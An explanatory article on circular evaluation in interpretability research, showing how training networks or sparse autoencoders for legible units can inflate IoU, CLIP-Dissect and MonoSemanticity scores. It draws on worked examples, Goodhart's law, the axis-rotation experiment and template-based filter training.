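# When training for interpretability inflates the interpretability scores used to judge it

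## How a unit in a neural network is scored for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms that a person can follow. Much of this work looks at single units, which are channels, neurons or learned directions whose activity researchers can read as a number or a map. If a unit is active when there is a dog in the picture and quiet when there is none, a person can call it a dog unit and use that name to reason about the network. A concept-alignment score is any number that measures how closely a unit's activity matches a concept. Researchers first used such scores to compare networks that nobody had designed to be legible. Later they began to train networks for legible units and to judge the results with much the same scores. Judging legibility by a score that training directly pushes up is circular evaluation, because the score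 can rise whether or not anyone understands the network better.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) attached a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the image half of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as many units, only a few of which are active at once. They scored each unit for how well it matched a word and how well it could steer a second model's output toward that word. They then deleted the units with the lowest combined scores and added new ones, which they trained to match a list of concepts chosen in advance. They reported that the resulting SAE was 32.1% more interpretable.

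Both steps tend to raise the interpretability score. Deleting low-scoring units raises the average of those that remain, even if none of them changes, and a unit trained to match a concept should match it. The gain may still be real, and steering also improved, by 14.5%. But the 32.1% gain in the score isn't enough to establish that, because of how the score is calculated.

### Units, activation maps and the training loss

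A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. An image enters as a grid of numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. In a convolutional network, the type used in most early scoring work, a unit applies one small set of weights at every position of the image. The unit's output is an activation map, a coarse grid of perhaps 13 by 13 numbers that are high where the unit responds strongly. In other networks, a unit may give a single number for the whole input.

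Training sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights and compares the network's answers with the right ones to compute the loss, a single number that grows with the error. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. An ordinary classifier's loss depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward having a dog unit, but such units still develop. In a network learning to name scenes such as kitchens and coasts, object and part units began to appear after about 10,000 rounds of training on 256 images each.

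An interpretability regulariser asks for them outright. In its simplest form it is a second term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{interp}}$$

The first term of the loss measures errors on the task. The second, $L_{\text{interp}}$, measures how far the units are from some ideal of legibility, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Training lowers $L_{\text{interp}}$ in any way the weights allow. If $L_{\text{interp}}$ closely resembles the score that researchers apply afterwards, a high score mostly confirms that training lowered $L_{\text{interp}}$.

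### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reported the figure for the scene network and introduced the score that most later work adopts or disputes. The paper treats each unit as if it were meant to outline a concept in a picture, and scores the unit by comparing its outlines with labelled ones.

The labelled outlines come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues compiled from five existing image collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to specific pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled cat, leg and black.

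To get an outline from a unit, Network Dissection runs all the Broden images through the network and collects the unit's activation maps. The maps hold graded values, so each unit $k$ has a threshold $T_k$ that determines which positions fall inside the outline. $T_k$ is the value that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Network Dissection then enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours. The unit counts as firing wherever the enlarged map reaches $T_k$.

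The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels in image $x$ where the unit fires, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labeled with the concept, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a set. The sums over images are computed before the division, so a unit gets one score per concept for the whole dataset. The sums exclude images that have no labels in the concept's category, such as images without any part labels when the concept is a part.

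Suppose the concept is dog and the dataset has three images of 100 pixels each.

| Image | Dog pixels | Firing pixels | Overlap | Combined area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 18 | 8 | 60 |

The IoU is 8/60, or about 0.13. The unit misses the dog in image B completely, and more than half of its firing pixels fall outside the dog pixels. It still counts as a dog detector under Bau and colleagues' rule, which sets the cut-off at 0.04. With the same 50 dog pixels and 18 firing pixels, an overlap of three pixels would have been enough.

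When a unit passes the cut-off for several concepts, it keeps the label with the highest IoU. A layer's score is then the number of different concepts its units detect, so ten units that detect dogs add only one. This count depends on the particular units and is a poor measure of how well the layer can classify. Randomly rotating the units' axes cut the count by 80% without reducing the layer's power to classify. The count also grows with the size of the layer. Bau and colleagues built a variant of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 768 units in its last convolutional layer instead of 256. The wider layer detected many more concepts, while the network's accuracy changed by no more than about half a percentage point. Anyone trying to understand that layer would also have three times as many units to examine.

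They also compared the labels with human judgements, in a study that *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes more fully. The network was an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In earlier work, human raters had written short phrases for its units after looking at the image patches that activated each one most. More raters, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, confirmed the phrase for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, and the study used only those units. Raters then saw fifteen images, with the regions that most activated the unit highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

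In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Acceptance also varied with the kind of concept. For scene units in the last layer, they accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human ones, whereas for texture units they accepted 39% and 96%.

These results are decent for an automatic method, at least in the deeper layers, but they cover less than the headline figure suggests. The comparison excluded the 62 units that people had found hard to describe, and the raters who judged the rest saw only the regions of strongest response. A label can fit all fifteen of those images and still be wrong about the many thousands of others.

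### Limits of the IoU score

Bau and colleagues pointed out that their method is only as good as its dataset. A unit that responds to something recognisable but absent from Broden's list gets a low score. The list can also lead to a unit being labelled with a related concept. For one unit in the scene network, people wrote "windows", but the method labelled it "chequered", the closest match in the list.

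Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, criticized these results, noting that even the best examples shown reached an IoU of only about 0.3 and that the cut-off of 0.04 was unexplained. In ResNet, the network with the highest count, only a small fraction of units passed that cut-off for any concept. About a quarter of Broden's concepts matched a unit, and as many as 37 units shared the label "airplane".

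Bau and colleagues had already found that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks, but whether a single unit counts as an airplane detector can still depend on the cut-off.

Scores are low partly because of how the threshold is set. Each unit fires on roughly 0.5% of all pixels. Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of them. A unit that fired only on that colour would reach an IoU of about 0.5/9, or 0.055, which is barely above the cut-off. The IoU is also limited for concepts that cover much less than 0.5% of the pixels, because the unit fires on a larger area than the concept occupies. An IoU of 0.05 may therefore be close to the maximum for one concept and far below it for another, so it is safer to compare networks on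 the same concept than to compare different concepts within a network.

Freiesleben argues that part of a model must meet two conditions to represent a concept. It must be active when the concept is present (coactivation), and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions (functional role). His most serious objection to the IoU is that it measures only coactivation, which no choice of cut-off could fix. A unit that outlined every dog in Broden to the pixel would get the same score whether or not later layers used its output.

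### CLIP-Dissect and the MonoSemanticity score

Labelled pixels are expensive, and two newer scores do without them. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, take three inputs: the network under study, a set of images that need no labels, and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP rates how well each word fits each image. The method averages the unit's activation map into one number per image, finds the images with the highest values, and looks for the word that fits them best. The usual formula is

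$$\text{score}(t,k) = \log \mathbb{E}[p(t \mid B_k)] - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $p(t \mid B_k)$ is the probability, by CLIP's ratings, that word $t$ fits the whole set $B_k$ of images that belong to unit $k$, and $p(t)$ is the same quantity averaged over the layer's units. Subtracting the second term marks down words that suit almost anything. Out come a word for the unit and a number for the fit, the CLIP-Dissect score.

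Oikarinen and Weng found the word to be a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. The method ignores where in the image a unit fires, and in practice it counts only the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly. It also relies heavily on the similarities CLIP has learned. With a set of images that contained no dogs, it still assigned the correct breed to 46 of 118 units for dog breeds. This is impressive, but it is also a warning, because the labels came from CLIP's associations.

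The labels from both methods depend on which images are used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, randomly resampled the images 100 times and relabelled units of a ResNet-50 each time. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which tended toward abstractions such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suspect this is because only Network Dissection uses information about location.

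The MonoSemanticity score also doesn't use a verbal description of the unit. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a set of images, the unit's activity on each, and a separate image model, usually DINOv2, that measures how similar two images are. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, and a pair counts more the more strongly both images activate the unit. A unit that responds only to close-ups of koalas scores near 1. Scores also depend on which image model is used. The original units of a CLIP network average about 0.01 with DINOv2 and about 0.48 with another version of CLIP.

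To see whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues showed raters the sixteen images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs of units, with three answers per pair, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90% for the widest gaps. The question was about visual similarity, so the result supports the score as a measure of similarity. Raters were not asked to name the concept or predict how a unit would respond to a new image.

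### Testing the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 metrics for grading a unit's label. It first shows that nearly all of them can be computed from two lists, one of the unit's activity on each input and one of whether the concept is present in that input. Its example uses six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three, so the right label is "pet".

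| Label | Share of firing inputs that show the concept (recall) | Share of the concept's inputs on which the unit fires (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog". IoU gives the top mark to the right label only.

Two sanity checks test whether a metric detects a worse description. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a unit's correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds false labels until there are twice as many labels, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric's score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted how often each metric's score fell noticeably, on real units from vision and language models and on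 simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. To pass, a metric's score had to fall for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests.

Five of the 18 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Adding false labels never lowered recall. On real units, removing half the labels lowered precision in only 46% of cases. Plain accuracy failed both tests, because a rare concept is absent from nearly all inputs and the unit is silent on nearly all of them, so the two lists agree almost everywhere regardless of the label. Rarity explains most of the failures, and it is a pressing problem for SAEs, whose units are meant to fire rarely. Even correlation failed the extra-labels test once half of the sample consisted of the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, a common sampling method in work on language models.

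IoU did fairly well on these tests. It fell for 93.6% of real units in the missing-labels test and for 99.8% in the extra-labels test. It did less well on units whose true concept is known, such as the output units of a classifier. When Oikarinen and colleagues ranked the metrics by how reliably they scored correct labels above incorrect ones, IoU had an average rank of 6.7 over ten set-ups, compared with 1.6 for correlation. They suspect the threshold is the cause, since turning graded activity into a yes or a no discards information.

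The formula behind CLIP-Dissect passed with some settings and failed with others. The human check from 2017 does worse, because asking raters whether a phrase describes a unit's strongest regions measures recall, or something very close to it. Raters who saw fifteen highlighted dogs could have accepted "animal" as reasonably as "dog". The 71% therefore shows that most of the automatic labels were true of the strongest responses, but not how many were too broad.

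Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. The tests make a unit's label worse while leaving the unit unchanged, whereas training for interpretability changes the unit to better match a fixed concept. A metric can be very good at spotting a bad label for a given unit and still be unable to show whether a unit changed by this training does anything useful in the model.

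### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Claims that one network is more interpretable than another usually rest on one of three properties, each supported by different evidence. The weakest property is concept match, which means that a unit's activity corresponds to a labelled or named concept. IoU and the CLIP-Dissect score measure concept match. The MonoSemanticity score measures a related property, whether the inputs that activate the unit most strongly resemble one another.

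Human prediction or description is a more demanding standard. A person who has studied the unit, or who knows its label, should be able to say which inputs will activate it and which will not. The dog unit in the worked example has a respectable IoU, yet anyone who relied on its name would guess wrong about image B. Conversely, a unit for something missing from Broden may be easy for a person to describe and still have an IoU close to zero. Direct evidence comes from testing people, though researchers often use a language model instead.

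Causal role concerns whether the model itself uses the unit in the way its label suggests. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene on the unit. They can switch it off (ablation), copy its activity from one input into the run on another (activation patching), or raise and lower its activity to push the output toward or away from a concept (steering).

In the data that Kulkarni and colleagues collected before they altered their SAE, concept match was only weakly related to causal role. For each of the SAE's 65,536 units, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, forced the unit's activity to a fixed value, and asked for one word on what the image showed. The steering score measured how close that word was to the unit's CLIP-Dissect label. Of the units with an above-average concept match, 49% also steered better than average, compared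 with 41% of those with a below-average match. Wrong labels may explain some of the mismatch, because a mislabeled unit will seem to steer badly even if it has a strong and consistent effect on the output.

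## When a score that was trained for is still evidence

Researchers train image classifiers to give correct answers and then judge them by their accuracy. This isn't considered circular as long as the test images are new. Someone who trains units to match concepts and then reports a higher concept-alignment score can fairly ask why interpretability should be different.

A score that was trained for is still evidence when the score is itself the goal. If an editor wants a unit that outlines dogs so that software can cut them out of photographs, a higher IoU on new photographs is the desired result, even though the unit was trained to raise it. The score is weaker evidence when it stands in for something else. Most people who report IoU have no use for the outlines. They want to know whether a person could predict what the units do, or whether the model relies on them as their labels suggest,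 and IoU measures neither.

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) traces the difference to whether the correct answers are withheld. Accuracy compares a model's predictions with labels the evaluator withheld from it. Most interpretability metrics have no withheld answer because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. A method can therefore search directly for whatever scores best.

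Zhou and Shah did that, and their result is the best evidence that optimising an interpretability score need not make it unreliable. The explanations they studied rank the words of a film review by how much each matters to a model's verdict. The score they optimised tracks the model's confidence as words are removed in order of importance and, separately, as they are put back in that order. A direct search for the best ranking reached 0.72, against 0.65 for LIME, the best of five standard methods. The search also came first on one of four other scores and near the middle on the rest. Finally, they scrambled the reviews' labels and planted words that revealed the new labels, so that a retrained model had to rely on those words. The search found the planted words about as well as the standard methods did.

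This only partly supports training for interpretability. Zhou and Shah optimised the explanation without changing the model, and their score already depended on the model's output. An interpretability regulariser changes the model itself, and IoU does not depend on the model's output.

### Two ways to raise a score

A simple sum shows what can go wrong:

$$\text{score} = \text{understandability} + \text{everything else that moves the score}$$

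For IoU, "everything else" includes the size of the region where a unit fires and which images happen to be in the test set. For the CLIP-Dissect score, it includes CLIP's own associations. Training on the score, or on something close to it, can raise either term.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this sum in the general form $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They ask what happens to $G$ when someone keeps only the candidates with the highest $M$.

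Whether a high score is still evidence depends on how often the discrepancy $\xi$ takes extreme values. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and both follow bell curves, the goal's average share of a high score is the square of the correlation between score and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, about 81% of a high score comes from the goal on average. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than on a bell curve, the top candidates may score high mostly because of $\xi$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, with such a discrepancy and a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

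Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal $G$ and the discrepancy $\xi$ are independent. In the benign case, the score stops distinguishing among the best candidates, but the goal keeps rising with the score. In the weak case the goal stalls below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. They note that in practice nobody can observe the goal or the discrepancy directly, so we cannot tell from a rising score alone which case applies.

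These results also limit what earlier validation studies can show. The human raters who checked Network Dissection's labels looked at units of an AlexNet not trained for IoU, so their agreement is evidence about ordinary networks. Training for IoU favours networks that are unusual in the property the score rewards, and the raters' agreement may not extend to those networks.

In this made-up example, ten pictures have 100 pixels each, and five each contain a dog that covers 20 pixels. A unit labelled "dog" fires on a total of 40 pixels across the ten pictures. Two networks, P and Q, start with this same unit and are trained to raise its IoU, while the total stays at 40, much as Network Dissection's threshold fixes it. A person who knows only the label predicts that the unit will fire on every picture with a dog and on no others.

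| | Dog pictures where the unit fires | Other pictures where it fires | IoU | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2, with 10 pixels each | 2, with 10 pixels each | 20/120 = 0.17 | 5 of 10 |
| Network P | 3, with 10 pixels each | 1, with 10 pixels | 30/110 = 0.27 | 7 of 10 |
| Network Q | 2, with 15 pixels each | 2, with 5 pixels each | 30/110 = 0.27 | 5 of 10 |

Both networks' scores rise by the same amount. In P, the unit now fires on a dog it used to miss and no longer fires on a picture without one, so its label is more reliable. In Q, the unit fires on the same four pictures as before but covers more of the two dogs. Q's gain is real because its outlines are better, but anyone who relies on the label will be wrong as often as before.

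### Degrees of circular evaluation

An evaluation is more circular the more likely its score was to rise even without a gain in understanding. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a training method has a 50% chance of making units easier to understand, and that the score rises 95% of the time when it succeeds. If the score also rises 90% of the time when the method fails, a higher score raises the probability that the units are easier to understand only from 50% to 51%. If the score rises only 30% of the time when the method fails, a higher score raises that probability to 76%.

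The second percentage depends largely on how much the training loss and the score overlap. The table is ordered from most overlap to least.

| What the loss and the score share | What a gain shows |
|---|---|
| The same formula and the same data | The training lowered its loss, perhaps by memorising examples |
| The same formula, with fresh data for the score | The units have the trained property on new data of the same kind |
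| The same labels or teacher model, with different formulas | The gain does not hinge on one formula, but it may reproduce errors in the labels or the teacher |
| A side-property, such as compact activation | The units may have gained only the side-property |
| Nothing known | Something improved that the loss did not ask for |

Fresh data helps with memorisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, as a case of Goodhart's law, because accuracy on the training sample is used as a proxy for accuracy on all such data. New examples close the gap between those two accuracies, but not the one between IoU and a person's ability to predict the unit. On ten new pictures of the same kind, network Q would again score about 0.27, and the label would again be right half the time.

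New examples can also repeat a coincidence in the old ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. A neuron fires whenever the model translates "doctor" into a masculine Spanish noun. It could be a doctor neuron or a male neuron, and any amount of new text from the same source would fit both labels equally well. Only text about a man who isn't a doctor or a doctor who isn't a man, such as a sentence about a male nurse, could show which label is right.

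A teacher model, which is a trained model whose outputs replace human labels, carries the same risk. If one version of CLIP guides the training and another does the scoring, units can move closer to what CLIP classifies as a dog, including its mistakes, and changing the scoring formula won't reveal this. Kulkarni and colleagues' SAE faces this risk because its training and scoring use related concept models.

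A side-property shared by the loss and the score is harder to notice, because the loss may not involve concepts. For example, a loss that makes an image filter activate in one compact region can raise the filter's overlap with large objects, even if the filter responds to a different kind of object each time.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured how far such a gain extends to scores that were not trained for in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a network to classify brain tumours in MRI scans and to produce heatmaps that changed in the same way as the scan when it was flipped or cropped. The heatmaps mark the regions that support the network's answer. The heatmap loss never used the outlines radiologists had drawn around the tumours, yet the hottest pixel fell inside the outline in 36.0% of scans,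 up from 27.2%, and the share of total heat inside the outline rose from 11.2% to 18.0%.

The training did not directly build in that agreement, so the agreement is a real finding about where the heat lies. It does not establish that the heatmaps came to reflect the network's reasoning more accurately. To test this, Akter and colleagues changed parts of each scan in order of heat and tracked the network's confidence. One measure improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. These differences are about as large as the variation between the five data splits, so they are weak evidence in either direction. Earlier work had already given reason for caution by showing that tumour type in this dataset can be guessed from parts of the scan outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues recommend separately reporting the trained property, agreement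 with outlines and the model's reliance on the marked regions, though their own study does not measure the trained property numerically.

A few evaluations include a score that the training did not target. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports three measures of trained properties and a fourth measure, of whether concepts point to related words, which no loss directly supervises. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, a nested design called the Matryoshka SAE was slightly worse than its rivals at reproducing a model's activity, which SAE training rewards, but much better at separating concepts from one another. Ranking SAEs by the trained property alone would have undervalued it.

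Even a score that isn't part of any training loss can lose its independence if researchers keep whichever design scores best on it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes this as the way SAE research normally proceeds, where researchers compare small design changes on a shared set of scores and later work builds on the winner. If the scores rank designs badly, researchers put effort into changes that only look like progress.

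A score that is independent of training can also measure the wrong thing. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a standard way of grading circuits, which are sets of model components that together do one job, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They made controlled edits to already identified circuits, so no search or training could have exploited the grading. The grading still ranked some candidate circuits in the wrong order. This method replaces the signals from outside the circuit, which changes the conditions in which the remaining components work.

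### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues' rotation of a layer's axes is the clearest evidence that a concept-alignment score can change independently of the information a network encodes. They wanted to test whether it makes sense to name single units. Concepts might lie along most directions in a layer, where a direction is any weighted mixture of units, and then a single unit would match concepts no better than a random mixture would. Alternatively, training might align concepts with individual units.

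A layer with 256 units describes each position in an image by 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates of the points but not the distances between them. Suppose a layer has only two units, and a dog produces the activity (3, 0) and a wheel (0, 3). The first unit can be named "dog" and the second "wheel". After a rotation by 45 degrees, the dog becomes (2.1, 2.1) and the wheel (−2.1, 2.1). The second unit now responds equally to both and has no obvious name, although dogs and wheels are as easy to tell apart as before.

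Bau and colleagues did this to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They drew a rotation $Q$ at random from all possible rotations of the 256 axes, applied it to the layer's output, and ran Network Dissection on the result. This rotation cut the number of detected concepts by 80%. They also rotated the axes partway, in small steps, and the count fell as the angle grew. If concepts lay along most directions, the count should have stayed about the same.

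The loss of matching units costs the network nothing. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's output on image $x$ and $g$ for the rest of the network, so that the answer is $g(f(x))$. After the rotation, the layer's output is $r = Qf(x)$. A new upper part, $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$, first turns the axes back and then does what $g$ did:

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The two networks give the same answer to every image. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network can learn from the rotated layer without being given the reverse rotation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and ten times on an object network, and the drop in matching units recurred in both.

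For the concept "head", the best rotated direction looked highly consistent when judged by eye from the images that activated it most strongly, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

The original axes are probably special because the simple function that follows the weighted sums acts on each unit separately, so mixing units before it is different from mixing them afterwards. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment on networks with and without this function at the layer's output. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which has it, rotation again reduced the number of matching units. In a version of ResNet-50 without it, the number did not fall, and in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it there, the number rose. The last two networks had far fewer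 matching units than the ordinary ResNet-50 before rotation.

The count of matching units therefore partly measures how well a layer's axes line up with concepts, and training choices unrelated to legibility can affect it. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activity to speed up training, lowered the count considerably while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes drift during training.

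Rotation can also raise the score without changing any of a network's weights. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) took trained networks and learned a new set of axes for the last layer that still has spatial positions. Without using concept labels, they searched for a rotation after which each position in an image strongly activates at least one axis but only a few, and they penalised axes that almost never fire. They then named each axis using one part of Broden and scored it on another part. The new axes scored higher than the original units.

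Such a gain can be useful, because better axes may help a person understand a layer. But it changes only the description of the network. This suggests comparing a network trained to have legible units with an ordinary network on well-chosen axes, which is a stricter test than the usual comparison with an ordinary network on its original axes. If the ordinary network then scores just as high, the special training has achieved nothing that a rotation after ordinary training could not.

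### Deciding in advance what would refute a claim

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and should state in advance what result would prove them wrong. Their main cautionary example is heatmaps of the kind used on the brain scans. Several popular methods produced nearly the same heatmaps after researchers replaced all of a model's trained weights with random ones. The heatmaps looked sensible because they traced the edges of objects, which people find meaningful anyway. Comparing against a randomised model could have refuted the methods much earlier, but people who used them had seldom done so.

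They show how to strengthen a claim, using an example about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature. The weakest version is that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no experiment could refute because "foundation" has no definite meaning. A better version is that such neurons exist, but finding some is little evidence that the network needs them. The next version is that switching them off will lower accuracy.

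The strongest prediction specifies where accuracy should fall and by how much. Switching off a neuron selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and switching off a more selective neuron should reduce it more. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network represents curves mainly along a direction spread over many neurons. In that case, silencing that direction should reduce accuracy more than silencing single neurons. This is a serious possibility after the rotation experiment, since a high score for single neurons doesn't rule it out.

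Training can serve as such a test. In earlier experiments, Leavitt and Morcos added a loss that discouraged neurons from favouring particular classes of image. If networks needed selective neurons, their performance should have dropped, but it mostly did not, and in some cases it improved. These experiments could produce evidence against the importance of selectivity, whereas rewarding selectivity and then measuring it could hardly have done so.

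The same approach would work for the made-up dog unit. Before training, the researchers could state that people who know the label will predict the unit's activity on new pictures more accurately than they did for the original unit. Network P would pass this test and network Q would fail it, despite their equal IoU. To claim that the model uses the unit as a dog detector, the researchers would need a separate prediction, such as that switching the unit off harms recognition of dogs more than recognition of other animals.

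Lee and colleagues add two requirements to falsifiability. A claim should be reproducible, meaning it holds across repeated runs and on different data, and predictive, meaning it can be used to predict how the model will behave in untested conditions. They rate four families of methods and find that none clearly meets all three standards. Concept bottlenecks, layers that must predict named concepts before the model can answer, pass on falsifiability but fail on prediction. SAEs fail on reproducibility, partly because the concepts they find depend on their training data, and get a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are the judgements of a position paper, but they give a reason to check whether a unit keeps its meaning when someone retrains the SAE on different text, which a single score does not measure.

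## Training image filters to respond to one object part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) modified four image classifiers to make them easier to interpret. They trained each filter (a unit in a convolutional neural network, or CNN) near the top to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a bird's head. They then measured interpretability with the score from Network Dissection, which was published the same year. The average filter's score rose by more than half in all four networks.

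Most later work on interpretable filters starts from this design, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025). The design is also a clear example of a loss and a score that both reward a property other than interpretability itself, in this case compact activity.

### The templates and the mask

In an ordinary CNN, a filter near the top may respond to both a cat's head and its legs. Zhang and colleagues wanted each filter to respond to only one part, without labeling parts by hand. They assumed that a pattern that appears in many places at once is probably a texture, while a part such as a head appears once. A good part filter should then produce a map with a single compact peak when its animal is in the picture, and a blank map otherwise.

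They wrote this ideal down as a set of templates. If a filter's activation map has $n$ by $n$ cells, there are $n^2$ positive templates, one for each place where the peak could be. The template for a peak at cell $\mu$ has the value

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{d}{n},\; -1\right)$$

at cell $(i,j)$, where $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from that cell to the peak, $\tau$ is a small constant and $\beta$ is 4. On a map of 14 by 14 cells, and leaving out $\tau$, the value is 1 at the peak, 0.71 one step away, 0.43 at two steps and 0.14 at three. From four steps onward it is negative. One more template, for pictures without the part, is negative everywhere.

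The templates have two uses, the simpler of which is as a mask. For each picture, the mask layer finds the strongest cell in the filter's map and takes the template centred there. It multiplies the map by the template cell by cell and sets negative results to zero. Only cells less than a quarter of the map's width from the peak can stay above zero, which is at most 25 of the 196 cells, and these are weakened more the farther they are from the peak. The next layer receives only this masked map.

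The network applies the mask to every picture, during and after training. The mask always uses a positive template, even when the filter's animal is absent, because at test time the network isn't given a label for the animal in the picture.

### The loss and its two effects

The templates' other use is in the loss. For each filter, it is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's maps and the templates:

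$$\text{Loss}_f = -\sum_{T} p(T) \sum_{x} p(x \mid T)\, \log \frac{p(x \mid T)}{p(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the filter's map for one picture and $T$ is a template. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so the loss is low when each map clearly fits one template and no other. The fit comes from multiplying the map and the template cell by cell and adding up the results:

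$$p(x \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z_T} \exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}\, t_{ij}\Big)$$

$Z_T$ is the sum of the exponential over all the maps, which makes the values add up to 1. With the paper's settings, all 197 templates for a 14 by 14 map start out equally likely.

Zhang and colleagues show that this loss equals a constant plus the uncertainty about whether a picture shows the filter's animal, given the map, and the uncertainty about where the peak is, given that the animal is there. Reducing both should produce a filter that responds to one category and fires in one place.

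To apply the loss, the method assigns each filter to the animal whose pictures activate it most. For pictures of that animal, training favours activity close to the filter's peak response and discourages activity further away. For other pictures, it discourages all activity. The usual classification loss still applies.

The loss does not depend on what the picture shows where the filter's response peaks. A filter that peaked on the head of one horse and the hoof of another could have as low a loss as one that always peaked on the head. Consistency has to come from the filter applying the same weights to every picture, which tends to make it respond to similar patterns. The score can therefore measure consistency, which the loss did not directly require.

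### The scores and the gains

The part score keeps Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold but computes a separate IoU for each picture. A filter matches a part in a picture if the IoU is above 0.2. The filter's match rate for a part is the percentage of pictures showing that part where the filter matches it. The filter's score is its highest match rate for any part, and the network's score is the average of its filters' scores.

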